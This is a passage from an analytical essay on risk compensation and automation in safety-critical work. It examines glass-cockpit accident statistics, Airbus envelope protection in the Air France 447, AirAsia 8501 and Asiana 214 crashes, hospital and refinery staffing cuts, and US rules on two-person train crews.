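Protection is harder to feel in a control room than in a car, which should weaken risk compensation. But professionals also learn about protection from manuals and training. Most drivers with anti-lock brakes had received no instruction in them, while a grid operator may know which relay would disconnect a power line and how quickly. If knowing about protection is enough to cause compensation, operators may rely on protection that a driver would not notice.

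Procedures are the clearest reason to expect weaker compensation in professional operators. If a rule caps a power line at 850 megawatts, the operator can't accept 900, however safe it seems. Hoyes and colleagues argue that people can return to their old level of risk only as far as the situation lets them adjust their behaviour. Operators may still compensate in ways the rule doesn't cover. Wilde advises employers to reward the absence of accidents instead of specific safe acts, because people may do more of the rewarded act and become less careful in other ways. An operator who has to log a check every hour will do so, but may spend five seconds on the check instead of a minute.

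Drivers and professional operators discover their mistakes at very different speeds. People in Hoyes and colleagues' simulator adjusted within a ten-minute drive, so the researchers suggest that compensation on real roads takes months or years only because feedback is slow. They couldn't tell whether those people saw the danger at once or learned it from a few collisions and near misses. On the transmission line, the savings from a higher load appear within the hour, but an unsafe load may cause no trouble for years. Operators will therefore probably be slower than drivers to correct a safety margin that has become too thin. But companies can investigate near misses and circulate the reports, which private drivers rarely get.

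These differences don't add up to a single prediction, since one generous bonus could outweigh a thick book of procedures.

### What the simulators simulate

Simulator studies of risk homeostasis are mostly about driving too. *A review of risk homeostasis theory in simulated environments* (Glendon, Hoyes and colleagues, 1996) outlines five experiments, three of which used the Aston Driving Simulator, and reports support for some of the theory's central claims. Nothing suggests that the participants in the overtaking experiment by Hoyes and colleagues were professional drivers.

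Differences in reward also make it harder to apply the results to operators. In his doctoral thesis, *Risk homeostasis theory in simulated environments* (1992), Hoyes argued that earlier experiments were flawed because they rewarded participants with points. He simulated physical danger instead and relied on the task being rewarding in itself. That makes sense for driving, which people often enjoy, but operators don't run a transmission line at 860 megawatts for enjoyment. An operator with a production bonus is much like a participant collecting points, so the older games that Hoyes rejected may be better models of a control room than of a road.

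Researchers have also simulated process control, but to study questions other than risk compensation. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US nuclear regulator, examined how the level of automation and task demands affect workload, performance and trust in a simulated nuclear plant. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) studied workload and trust when software automates parts of an operating procedure. Neither workload nor trust is a measure of compensation, because an operator may trust the automation and have a low workload while keeping the same safety margin as before.

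It also matters whether the participants in a simulator study are students or professionals. *Novices as models of expert operators* reports that students and expert nuclear operators experienced comparable mental demands when their tasks were suitably matched, and concludes that students can stand in for experts when researchers look for safety problems related to workload. That conclusion shouldn't be extended to risk-taking, because students in an experiment have no licence to lose and no manager asking for more output, which are the main reasons to expect professionals to behave differently.

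Researchers could test risk compensation in professionals directly by having licensed operators run a simulated plant with and without an extra layer of protection. The operators would choose the output, with some paid a fixed sum and others paid by production, and the researchers would record how close each one ran to the failure point. To isolate the effect of the AI's learning, half the operators could receive advice from a fixed model and half from one that updates on their decisions. Such a test would be useful in the settings covered by AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI assistance for people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. However, an afternoon in a simulator would be weak evidence of how operators behave after five years without an accident.

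### Glass cockpits in light aircraft

Light aircraft provide evidence from equipment in actual use and from fatal accidents, though mostly from private pilots. In the early 2000s, manufacturers replaced round dials with computer screens that can show the aircraft's attitude and position, the weather and the terrain. In *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tested whether these "glass cockpits" had made flying safer by comparing 8,364 single-engine piston aircraft built between 2002 and 2006, some with the screens and some without.

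The investigators found 266 accidents between 2002 and 2008, 62 of them fatal. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2010), the share of accidents that were fatal was about twice as high with glass cockpits. Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training* gives fatal accident rates of 1.03 per 100,000 flight hours for glass cockpits and 0.43 for conventional ones. The difference in the rate for all accidents was less clear, with glass cockpits higher in 2006 and conventional ones higher in 2007.

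Compensation could explain this. A pilot who can see terrain and storms on a screen may accept a flight that she would once have cancelled. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the aviation regulator about the study, the NTSB reports that glass aircraft made longer trips, spent more time on instrument flight plans and had more accidents in cloud or poor visibility. But people who already wanted to make long trips in bad weather may have bought the newer cockpits. Pilots also used the conventional aircraft more for lessons, which tend to produce low-speed, survivable accidents on takeoff or landing. The pilots of glass aircraft were more experienced and better qualified, so a lack of general flying experience doesn't explain their deaths.

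The letter also describes a 2007 accident over Luna, New Mexico, in which the tube that measures airspeed became blocked. The pilot's glass cockpit lost its altitude and rate-of-climb readings as well as airspeed, whereas with dials only the airspeed indicator would have failed. The screen showed that a computer had failed, but not why. The new equipment could make this flight more dangerous even if the pilot took no extra risks. The NTSB's recommendations were mainly about training pilots and informing them about such failures.

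In *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, a reanalysis for the US pilots' association AOPA, Kenny (2012) objected that the NTSB had not accounted for a change in the fleet. Glass cockpits arrived at the same time as fast new designs from Cirrus and Columbia, which sold nearly all their aircraft with glass cockpits. Kenny followed about 20,000 aircraft built between 1996 and 2010 and counted their US accidents from 2001 to 2010. Nobody publishes flight hours by model, so he measured exposure in years of service.

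| Aircraft | Cockpit | Years of service | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-powered Cessna 172 and Piper PA-28 | Dials | 34,540 | 31 | 0.90 |
| | Glass | 6,750 | 4 | 0.59 |
| More powerful older designs | Dials | 50,310 | 60 | 1.19 |
| | Glass | 16,040 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Cirrus and Columbia | Dials | 3,110 | 6 | 1.93 |
| | Glass | 23,850 | 43 | 1.80 |
| All | Dials | 87,960 | 97 | 1.10 |
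| | Glass | 46,640 | 59 | 1.27 |

*Rates calculated from Kenny's counts.*

Glass cockpits have a higher fatal rate than dials overall but a lower rate in every group of aircraft, because Cirrus and Columbia aircraft, which have the highest fatal rates with either cockpit, account for 51 percent of the glass fleet's years of service and under 4 percent of the dial fleet's. If the glass fleet had contained the same mix of aircraft as the dial fleet, its fatal rate would have been about 0.72 instead of 1.27, roughly a third below the dial fleet's rate. That estimate depends heavily on 16 fatal accidents in the older designs, and Kenny considers such numbers too small to establish a difference. He told General Aviation News (2012) that the type of aircraft and how people fly it matter much more than the panel.

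The circumstances of the accidents also don't fit well with the idea that pilots with better screens chose to fly in worse weather. More than half of the fatal accidents in Cirrus and Columbia aircraft with glass cockpits happened by day in good visibility. About a third followed a stall, in which the wing loses lift, often because the aircraft is flying too slowly. Larger Cessnas with glass cockpits had almost 40 percent fewer fatal accidents per year of service from disorientation or loss of awareness, which a better display would be expected to help prevent.

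By contrast, accidents during takeoffs, landings and aborted landings were more common with glass panels in all three groups, by about 12 percent in the low-powered aircraft and 23 percent in the more powerful older designs. Risk compensation seems an unlikely reason, because pilots get most of their information then by looking outside. AOPA suggests that pilots may find it harder to read a glass panel quickly and accurately near the airport.

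Kenny's analysis therefore removes most of the apparent harm from glass cockpits, but it can't show that pilots didn't compensate. If screens made each flight in cloud safer and pilots then flew in cloud more often, his fatal accident rates per year of service would combine the two effects. He acknowledges that he had no data on flight conditions by aircraft model that could separate them.

The longer record makes a complete offset look unlikely. Trescott cites a rate of 1.18 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for all US general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) in 2007. General Aviation News' *Children of the Magenta Line* (2026) reports a record low of 0.65 in 2023, after screens, satellite navigation and tablet computers had spread through the fleet. If the two figures are comparable, the rate fell by 45 percent. Training and aircraft also changed, so the screens can't account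 for the whole decline.

Apart from instructors and some business pilots, the people in these studies are amateurs who decide for themselves whether to fly, so they are much more like private drivers than like the grid operator. If even they didn't cancel the benefit, operators with less freedom might not either. However, an operator also has an employer with an interest in the result.

### Electronic charts and parachutes

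Ships' officers are more like the operators of adaptive automation than drivers are, because they work for a company and follow procedures. A paper chart shows a ship's position only when someone plots it, whereas an electronic chart can show it continuously. Officers who are more certain of their position might pass closer to shallow water or spend less time looking out of the window. A fall in groundings after ships fitted electronic charts would not show whether officers did this. A rise would not show it either, because officers can also run aground by misreading the screen.

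Researchers could get a better comparison here than the NTSB had. International rules made electronic charts compulsory in stages between 2012 and 2018, on dates that depended on a ship's type and size. Researchers could compare ships whose deadline had passed with similar ships whose deadline had not, which would reduce the influence of owners' choices. Large ships broadcast their positions, so researchers could measure how far from shallow water each one passed. If ships passed closer to shallow water after their deadline, that would be direct evidence that crews, or the companies that plan their routes, had given up some of the protection the charts provided.

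Skydiving is a popular example of risk homeostasis, but most skydivers are amateurs. ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, claims without giving data that parachute deaths have hardly changed although equipment fails far less often, because jumpers who trust their equipment now open their parachutes too late. A shift in the causes of death towards late opening would prove little. Suppose that 20 people a year die because a parachute fails and 10 because they open it late. If better equipment prevents 15 of the failures and nobody jumps differently, late opening rises from a third of the deaths to two-thirds. A constant number of deaths would be stronger evidence, but only if people made the same number of jumps.

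Automatic openers make the late-opening explanation even less convincing because they protect against that mistake, releasing the reserve parachute if a jumper is still falling fast near the ground. Jumpers who wanted to trade the added safety for more risk would gain more from risks the opener doesn't cover, such as fast landings under a small parachute. To detect compensation, researchers would have to compare the rate of each kind of death per jump among jumpers with and without the device, allowing for the possibility that cautious people buy it first.

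### Suppressed, or moved to the employer?

Training and procedures may suppress compensation in professionals, who practise for emergencies, have colleagues check their work, and can lose their jobs for cutting corners. The NTSB puts the accident rate in general aviation at six times that of small commuter operators and 40 times that of large transport aircraft. But airliners also have two pilots, better equipment and better airports, which could explain part of the gap. A low accident rate also doesn't measure how professionals respond to added protection. The taxi drivers did compensate, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices. But taxi drivers work under few detailed procedures, so they are a weak test of whether procedures suppress compensation.

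The other view is that procedures move the choice of safety margin from the individual to the employer. Suppose the company's limit for the line is 850 megawatts and the operator keeps it at 800. A new controller holds the load steadier, so managers raise the limit to 900, and she now runs the line at 850. A study of her behaviour would find no compensation, because she has stayed 50 megawatts below the limit throughout. But the line fails at 1,000 megawatts, so its margin has shrunk by a quarter, from 200 to 150. Staffing margins can shrink in the same way if a company lets one operator cover two control desks because automation makes each desk quieter. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004) treats having enough staff for emergencies, as well as for normal operation, as an important part of showing that a hazardous plant is safe.

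Both views can be right, because they are about different people. Procedures probably make individual operators compensate less, at least in the tasks they cover, which is a good reason not to apply an offset share from taxi drivers to a control room. But this doesn't show that the joint system keeps its margin. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to record the written limits and the actual loading before and after the new equipment arrived.

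Moving the choice to the employer isn't necessarily bad, because a company can hire engineers to calculate how hot the line will get on a windless day, while a driver judges risk by how the car feels. Whether the company uses the calculation to protect the safety margin or to decide how much of it to sell as extra capacity depends on who would pay for an outage. An update to the learning controller could also raise the loading from 840 to 850 without the operator or a manager choosing the new figure.

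## What happens when pilots lose the envelope protection they rely on?

On Airbus airliners since the A320, a pilot can normally pull the control stick all the way back without stalling the aircraft. Computers between the stick and the control surfaces keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it can fly safely. Certain failures remove some or all of this protection mid-flight. Pilots who rely on it must then notice that it has gone, and fly without it while they deal with the failure.

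### Normal, alternate and direct law

Control laws are the rules that turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French accident bureau's investigation of the loss of Air France 447, explains how they work on the A330. Normal law limits pitch, bank, speed, load factor (lift divided by weight) and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Lift grows with angle of attack up to a critical value, beyond which the wing stalls.

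The computers rely on airspeed readings from three independent measuring systems. If one reading strays from the other two, the computers reject it. If the remaining two then disagree too much, or the speed in use drops by more than 30 knots within a second, the computers switch to alternate law. This removes the limit on angle of attack but keeps the limit on load factor. Some versions of alternate law also keep weaker forms of speed protection. Direct law has no protections, and the stick sets the position of the control surfaces.

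Suppose a pilot in cruise pulls the stick fully back and holds it there. In normal law, the nose rises and the aircraft slows, but the angle of attack stops short of the stall. If the engines can't sustain level flight, the aircraft sinks without stalling. In alternate law, the same movement still commands a load factor, but nothing stops the angle of attack from passing the critical value. A synthetic voice calls "stall, stall" before the aircraft stalls, and the pilot has to act on it. In direct law, the stick moves the elevators directly, and holding it back also ends in a stall.

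In high-altitude cruise at Mach 0.8, the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the stall warning, so moderate turbulence can set it off.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to alternate law, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The copilot in the right seat took the controls.

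The false readings lasted 29 seconds on the left display and at most 61 on the right. In the BEA's simulation, with no input on the stick, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. On the actual flight, the copilot moved the stick from side to side, almost to its stops, and pulled it back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and rapidly lost speed. His colleague read out the change to alternate law, noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The copilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

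The stall warning, which had sounded briefly twice at the start, began again at 2:10:51 and continued for 54 seconds. The copilot selected full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

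During the fall, the stall warning became misleading. When all the measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers reject the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stops. Each time the copilot lowered the nose enough for a reading to become valid again, the warning came back. At least twice he seems to have responded by pulling back, which silenced it.

### What the crew understood

Neither copilot ever mentioned the stall warning. The BEA suggests that the one flying may have "embraced the common belief that the aeroplane could not stall" and therefore dismissed it. This would be a clear case of reliance on envelope protection, but it is conjecture, because he left no account of what he believed. His colleague had announced the loss of protections 35 seconds before the long warning began, although he may not have taken in what that meant.

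The evidence that he thought the aircraft was going too fast is more direct. Fifty-one seconds into the stall warning, he said, "I have the impression we have speed." He then cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. His training had associated the shaking that precedes a stall with both stalling and excessive speed, though on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The flight director, a pair of crossbars showing the pilot where to point the nose, had also reappeared, set to a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Either the flight director or the belief that he was going too fast could have led him to pull back, even if he had never thought the aircraft was impossible to stall.

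The BEA also studied 13 other flights on which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, but all 13 aircraft stayed within their flight envelopes. None of the crews appears to have carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, so the failure to use it on Air France 447 was typical and can't by itself explain the crash. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, and five crews then deliberately descended. On a fourteenth flight, in 2003, both pilots pulled the nose up at first, but the crew pushed it down hard when the stall warning sounded.

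These 13 flights show that ordinary crews could lose the protection and keep control. Many pilots in such incidents still found the stall warning surprising or inconsistent with the other things they saw, so the BEA thinks other crews might also have ignored the first brief warnings on Air France 447. We can't tell from these flights how often losing protection leads to a crash, because the BEA chose them partly for their crew reports, and a crash without survivors produces no such report.

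### AirAsia 8501 and Asiana 214

AirAsia 8501, an A320, crashed into the Java Sea on 28 December 2014, killing 162 people. DW's *AirAsia final report blames crew, computer fault* (2015) traces the initial problem to a cracked solder joint in the system that limits rudder movement. The rudder system had malfunctioned 23 times in the previous year, according to Aviation Today (2015). It set off four alerts during the flight. AIN's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015) reports that someone then reset a computer's circuit breaker. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft went into alternate law. The crew lost control, and the stall warning continued until the recording ended.

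The sequence of events on AirAsia QZ8501 resembles that on Air France 447, although the airspeed readings were not the original problem. Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* mentions a nine-second delay before anyone took manual control, and apparent miscommunication between the pilots. The pilots may have delayed because they expected the automation to keep the aircraft safe, because they were surprised, or because each thought the other was flying. The Indonesian investigators' conclusion, as AIN quotes it, describes what the crew did but not what they expected from the protections, so calling this accident a case of over-reliance is an inference.

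Asiana 214 provides much better evidence of reliance, because the pilots survived. Their Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco on 6 July 2013 with 307 people on board. The pilots expected protection from the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust to hold a chosen speed. According to the NTSB, the pilot flying wanted to descend faster, but the autopilot mode he selected made the aircraft start to climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set on the panel. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change. The aircraft came in too low and too slow, and hit a seawall. Three people died (GBH, 2014).

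Roger Cox, who investigated the crew's part in the accident for the NTSB, writes that the autothrottle worked as designed. Shortly after the accident, each of the three pilots told investigators he had believed it would engage by itself and maintain the selected speed. They had an obvious interest in blaming the equipment, but their account fits the fact that nobody took over the thrust in time. FlightGlobal reports that the pilot flying also told investigators he lacked confidence in some of the aircraft's systems. He may have had little trust in the automation overall, even though he left the airspeed entirely to it.

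The crew had some reason to believe the autothrottle would hold their speed, because it does so in other modes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014), other pilots had found the autothrottle confusing and the manuals did not fully explain it. KQED reports that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. Complacency experiments usually test whether people notice that automation has failed, but these pilots had to notice that an autothrottle that was working properly had stopped holding the speed.

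### Do pilots forget how to fly?

Automation could also weaken the skills that pilots need when it disconnects. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next on the route, and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

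The study had only sixteen pilots, and it compared them with each other rather than tracking their skills over time. Pilots who daydream more might be worse at such tasks anyway. Still, the result suggests that pilots who hand-fly for an hour in clear weather would be practising the wrong skill, unless they also had to navigate or diagnose a fault.

The crew of Air France 447 needed to recognise that their instruments had failed. Both copilots said within seconds that the speed readings were wrong, but neither connected this with the procedure for it. The hand-flying was also poor, which fits the simulator results less well. One reason may be a lack of practice in those conditions. Neither copilot had trained in manual handling at high altitude. The one flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 takeoffs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for ten minutes around each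 of them, that comes to less than six hours, or about 1.5 percent of his flying time, all of it at low altitude.

He had never had the chance to learn to fly an A330 by hand at 35,000 feet in alternate law, so "lost skill" is a slightly misleading description. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots switched off system that might have averted crash* (2014), the NTSB panel similarly said that Asiana's trainee captain lacked training in landing manually.

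### Accident rates by generation of aircraft

The broader accident record suggests that envelope protection makes flying safer overall, a question that three accidents can't settle. Airbus's accident statistics divide airliners into generations. The third has screens and flight management computers, and the fourth adds electronic flight controls with envelope protection. Editions of these statistics have put the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents at least three-quarters lower in the fourth generation than in the third.

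Airbus sells aircraft with envelope protection, so it has an interest in this comparison. Newer aircraft also differ in other ways, and airlines that can afford them may train their pilots better. The fourth generation includes the Boeing 777, whose pilots can override the protections by pulling harder. But these accidents would mean that protection does more harm than good only if the other differences explained more than the whole gap, which seems unlikely.

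Airliners with envelope protection can have a low overall accident rate even if the rare flights that lose it are very dangerous. Suppose that in 10 million flights, unprotected airliners have four fatal loss-of-control accidents and protected airliners have one, which happens after protection is lost. If protection is lost on one flight in 10,000, there would be 1,000 such flights and one crash among them. The risk on those flights would be one in 1,000, compared with one in 2.5 million on the average unprotected airliner flight, even though protection would have prevented three of the four crashes.

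That difference also would not measure how much pilots had come to depend on protection, because something else has already gone wrong on nearly every flight that loses it. A fairer test would be to give crews from protected and unprotected airliners the same unexpected airspeed failure in a simulator, with the crews from protected airliners flying in alternate law, and compare how many stalled.

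### Risk-taking, missing skill or confusion?

There is little sign that pilots in these accidents took more risk because they felt protected. If they had, stricter limits or different incentives might help. The copilot of Air France 447 wanted to climb above the clouds, but the crew stayed lower, probably because they wanted more margin below the aircraft's recommended maximum altitude. They also turned 12 degrees to avoid weather. Some other crews made larger detours that night, but the BEA found no good reason to criticise how this crew had managed the route before the autopilot disconnected.

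Resetting the circuit breaker on AirAsia 8501 is a better candidate for risk-taking, since according to Flying it was outside recommended procedures. Three days earlier, the same captain had reported the same fault on the ground, and maintenance staff had responded by pulling and resetting circuit breakers, according to AeroInside. Repairing the solder joint would have removed the reason to do it again. Seeing the reset done safely on the ground may have made it seem harmless in the air. That looks more like Rasmussen's drift than risk compensation, since nothing suggests that anyone pulled the breaker because they felt protected.

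Pilots need practice to build the missing skill, so the BEA recommended that European regulators require regular exercises in handling an approaching stall by hand, including at high altitude. It also warned that pilots in simulator sessions usually know which failure is coming, so they don't learn how they react when startled. The grid operator could have the same problem if the controller failed while the line was carrying 860 megawatts. She would have to take over with 140 megawatts of margin instead of the original 200, and she might never have run the line at that load by hand.

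Confusion about modes needs clearer displays, simpler logic or better explanations. More hand-flying would do little to help a pilot know which mode the aircraft is in. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB recommended that the US aviation regulator require Boeing to revise its training manual to show pilots when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. Asiana wanted the autothrottle redesigned to maintain a safe speed even in HOLD. Asiana's remedy seems more reliable, because it doesn't depend on a tired pilot remembering an exception. For the Airbus, the BEA asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, which its pilots could not see directly. The modes on these aircraft were fixed, so pilots could learn them. That would be harder with a flight controller that adapts.

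The BEA's findings show risk compensation most clearly in the people who designed and approved the aircraft. On a conventional aeroplane, a pilot who tries to hold altitude while losing speed has to pull the stick farther and farther back, and can feel that something is wrong. The A330's computers hold the flight path without that pull. Certification authorities accepted this because envelope protection would prevent a stall. In alternate law that protection is lost, but the pilot still doesn't have to pull back to hold the flight path as the aircraft slows. If thrust is too low, the aircraft can slow down until it stalls without anyone touching the controls. The BEA thinks this may have made it harder for the copilot to recognise the stall.

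Training also relied on the protections. The copilots' stall exercises took place at about 10,000 feet and emphasized how the protections work in normal law. Airbus, Air France and the authorities also thought the risk of losing airspeed readings was under control, partly because a procedure existed, although crews repeatedly failed to use it. The pilots on Air France 447 had less safety margin without taking any extra risk themselves, because other people had already decided how much of it the protections could replace. An airline that wanted smaller flight crews because automation had reduced the workload would be making the same kind of trade.

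## Do organisations turn safety gains into smaller crews and more output?

When automation reduces the workload, managers can use up the safety gain by cutting staff, even if no operator becomes less careful. Suppose two control-room operators each run one desk, and each desk takes 9 hours of work in a 12-hour shift. A new controller halves the work, so the company gives both desks to one operator. She still works 9 hours and takes no extra risks. But if the controller fails, the two desks need 18 hours of work per 12-hour shift, which is more than she can do alone.

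The time that the controller saved looked like spare capacity to her managers. The wages saved by using smaller crews show up in the accounts every month, but nobody sees the lost safety margin until something goes wrong.

### The law of stretched systems

David Woods and Erik Hollnagel describe the "law of stretched systems" in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2006). It holds that organisations run every system at its capacity and use any improvement to work faster or do more. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, credit the idea to Hirschhorn, who said that "every system always operates at its capacity".

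Taken literally, the law is false. Grid companies hold generating plants in reserve, and Cook and Rasmussen themselves describe "high reliability" organisations, in fields such as commercial aviation and nuclear power, whose limits stay fairly fixed. Governments also regulate these fields closely. The law is more plausible as a prediction of what happens when nobody outside the organisation protects its safety margin.

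The miners' safety lamp is an old and disputed example. Humphry Davy's lamp of 1815 surrounded the flame with wire gauze, which made it less likely to ignite gas in the mine. In 1835, a committee of the British Parliament counted 447 deaths in the mines of Durham and Northumberland in the 18 years before the lamp, and 538 in the 18 years after. The committee attributed the increase to growth in coal output and to owners opening gassy seams they had previously left alone. These changes could raise deaths even if miners were no less careful than before.

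Deaths rose by 20 percent, so if output rose by more than that, there were fewer deaths per ton of coal than before. The early lamps could also fail if the gauze was damaged or the draught was strong, and deaths from such failures were not caused by owners using up a safety gain. The figures therefore can't show that the lamp made mining more dangerous, but they are consistent with the idea that owners used much of its benefit to mine coal they could not otherwise have reached.

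### Hospitals with no empty beds

Cook and Rasmussen (the Rasmussen who modelled migration toward the safety boundary) apply the law to hospitals. They describe a hospital as "going solid" when every unit is full. The term is nuclear power slang for a boiler that has filled completely with water, which makes it suddenly hard to control.

In one American hospital, surgery was held up because a relative was late to collect a patient who was ready to go home. Patient A could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. Patient B was in the recovery room, waiting for an intensive care bed. Patient C was in that bed but was well enough to move to an ordinary ward, where patient D was waiting for his relative. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks. In another case, staff cancelled an operation after the patient was under anaesthesia because the intensive care bed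 they were counting on had not become free. Starting operations before a bed was available had become routine.

Cook and Rasmussen blame the loss of slack on modern management and information systems, which allowed hospitals to remove inefficiencies that had also served as buffers. Even a little slack can prevent long waits. Suppose patients arrive at a scanner at random, day and night, and scan times also vary randomly. If the scanner is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait is the average scan time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*). The average wait is therefore 19 times the average scan time when the scanner is busy 95 percent of the time, but about 6 times when it is busy 85.5 percent of the time.

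| Scanner | Average scan | Patients per day | Busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 minutes | 68 | 95% | 6.3 hours |
| New, same number of patients | 18 minutes | 68 | 85.5% | 1.8 hours |
| New, more patients | 18 minutes | 76 | 95% | 5.7 hours |

A scanner that is 10 percent faster could cut the wait by almost three-quarters. If the hospital books more patients instead, the wait stays nearly as long as before, but eight more people a day get a scan. That may well be the better choice. The law of stretched systems predicts that managers will book the extra patients, but it doesn't imply that they are wrong to do so.

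Cook and Rasmussen warn that new information technology may bring no lasting gain in safety. An organisation that repeatedly crosses its own accepted limit without an accident tends to move the limit outward. They acknowledge that there was little research on this. Their evidence is individual cases, so we can't tell from it how often hospitals give up a safety gain this way.

### One operator for three units at Texas City

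On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces the accident to a distillation tower that workers overfilled while restarting a unit. About 15 minutes before the explosion, the operator at the control board saw a liquid level of 7.9 feet, when the actual level was 158 feet.

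That operator was running three units alone. BP had estimated that the routine work would take about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift if all three units ran steadily. The Board cites a study in which the workload more than doubled when a plant was in an abnormal state. If each unit accounts for a third of the routine work, doubling the work on one of them brings the total to 14 hours.

In 1999, BP cut fixed costs by nearly 25 percent and merged two board operators' posts at its Texas City refinery into one. It later added a third unit to the same post. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 recommended a second board operator during startups, but managers provided one only for certain steps. Five months before the explosion, an experienced supervisor again told managers that the three units needed two operators. An earlier review for Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had estimated that cutting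 staff by 18 percent at Texas City and another refinery would save $22 to $33 million. Those cuts would have left crews with nobody in reserve for peaks in the work.

Computerised controls let one person run three units from one room, but the Board attributes the merger of the posts to cost-cutting, not to better automation making the second operator unnecessary. In 2004, the refinery's managers even chose to rely on people rather than new hardware, while acknowledging a "shrinking margin for error". There is little sign that automation prompted the staffing cut or that managers used it to justify the decision.

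We also can't be sure that a second operator would have prevented the explosion. The level instrument was wrong, an alarm failed, and the operator had worked 29 consecutive 12-hour shifts. A colleague would have seen the same false reading, but might have had time to compare the flow of liquid into the unit with the flow out, which the control system showed on separate screens.

### One person in the locomotive

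According to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), technology allowed the average freight train crew to shrink from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. Diesel locomotives, for example, did not need a fireman to tend a boiler. The current dispute is about reducing crews from two people to one.

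Positive train control stops a train before it passes a stop signal or takes a curve too fast. By the end of 2020, it was working on all the main lines where US law requires it. In FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*, the large railroads' trade group argues that a federal rule requiring two-person crews conflicts with "technological advancement" and says that hundreds of smaller railroads have successfully used one-person crews. But the law did not require most small railroads to install positive train control, which suggests that employers want smaller crews with or without it. The technology probably makes it easier for them to defend a cut they already wanted.

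It also replaces only part of what the second person does. The engineer drives, while the conductor keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical problems. Most of the conductor's value may therefore come on the few days when something goes wrong.

There is little evidence about those days. In 2013, an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the fires killed 47 people. But the train had rolled away while parked and unattended, and Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. Later that year, a crew of several people helped contain an oil fire after a collision in Casselton, North Dakota. In 2019, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) dropped a proposed crew rule because its accident data did not show that one-person trains were less safe. But most trains had at least two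 people on board, so the data are weak evidence that one-person trains are equally safe.

The FRA reversed its position, and since June 2024 its rule has required two people on most freight trains. Large railroads can use one person only if they convince the agency that doing so is at least as safe. Small railroads can do so by notifying the agency and adopting certain safety rules, but they need approval to start carrying hazardous cargo this way. In August 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The judges considered whether the agency had acted within its powers and explained itself reasonably, not whether two people are safer. The dissenting judge objected that the agency had left the cost of the extra labour out of its analysis, according to *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Full Crew Railroad Regulation 2-1* by the National Taxpayers Union, a campaign group that supported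 the railroads in court.

The rule could still be struck down or repealed. Curley (2026) reports in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* that industry groups asked the full court in September to rehear the case. Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025) describes a bill in Congress to repeal the rule.

US regulators are also considering a trade of this kind at railroad crossings. School buses and trucks with hazardous cargo must currently stop at most crossings even when no train is coming. NPR's *School buses, hazmats, would no longer have to stop at many railroad* (2026) describes a proposal to drop this requirement at more than 70,000 crossings with automatic lights, bells or gates. The agency says fewer stops could save money and perhaps prevent other vehicles from running into the stopped ones. Automatic warnings make the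 change possible by determining which crossings would be exempt, but the agency doesn't give them as the reason for it. Between 2016 and 2024, trains hit no school buses and nine hazardous-cargo trucks. Opponents think the numbers are low because drivers have to stop, but they would also be low if the rule had become unnecessary.

### One pilot at the controls

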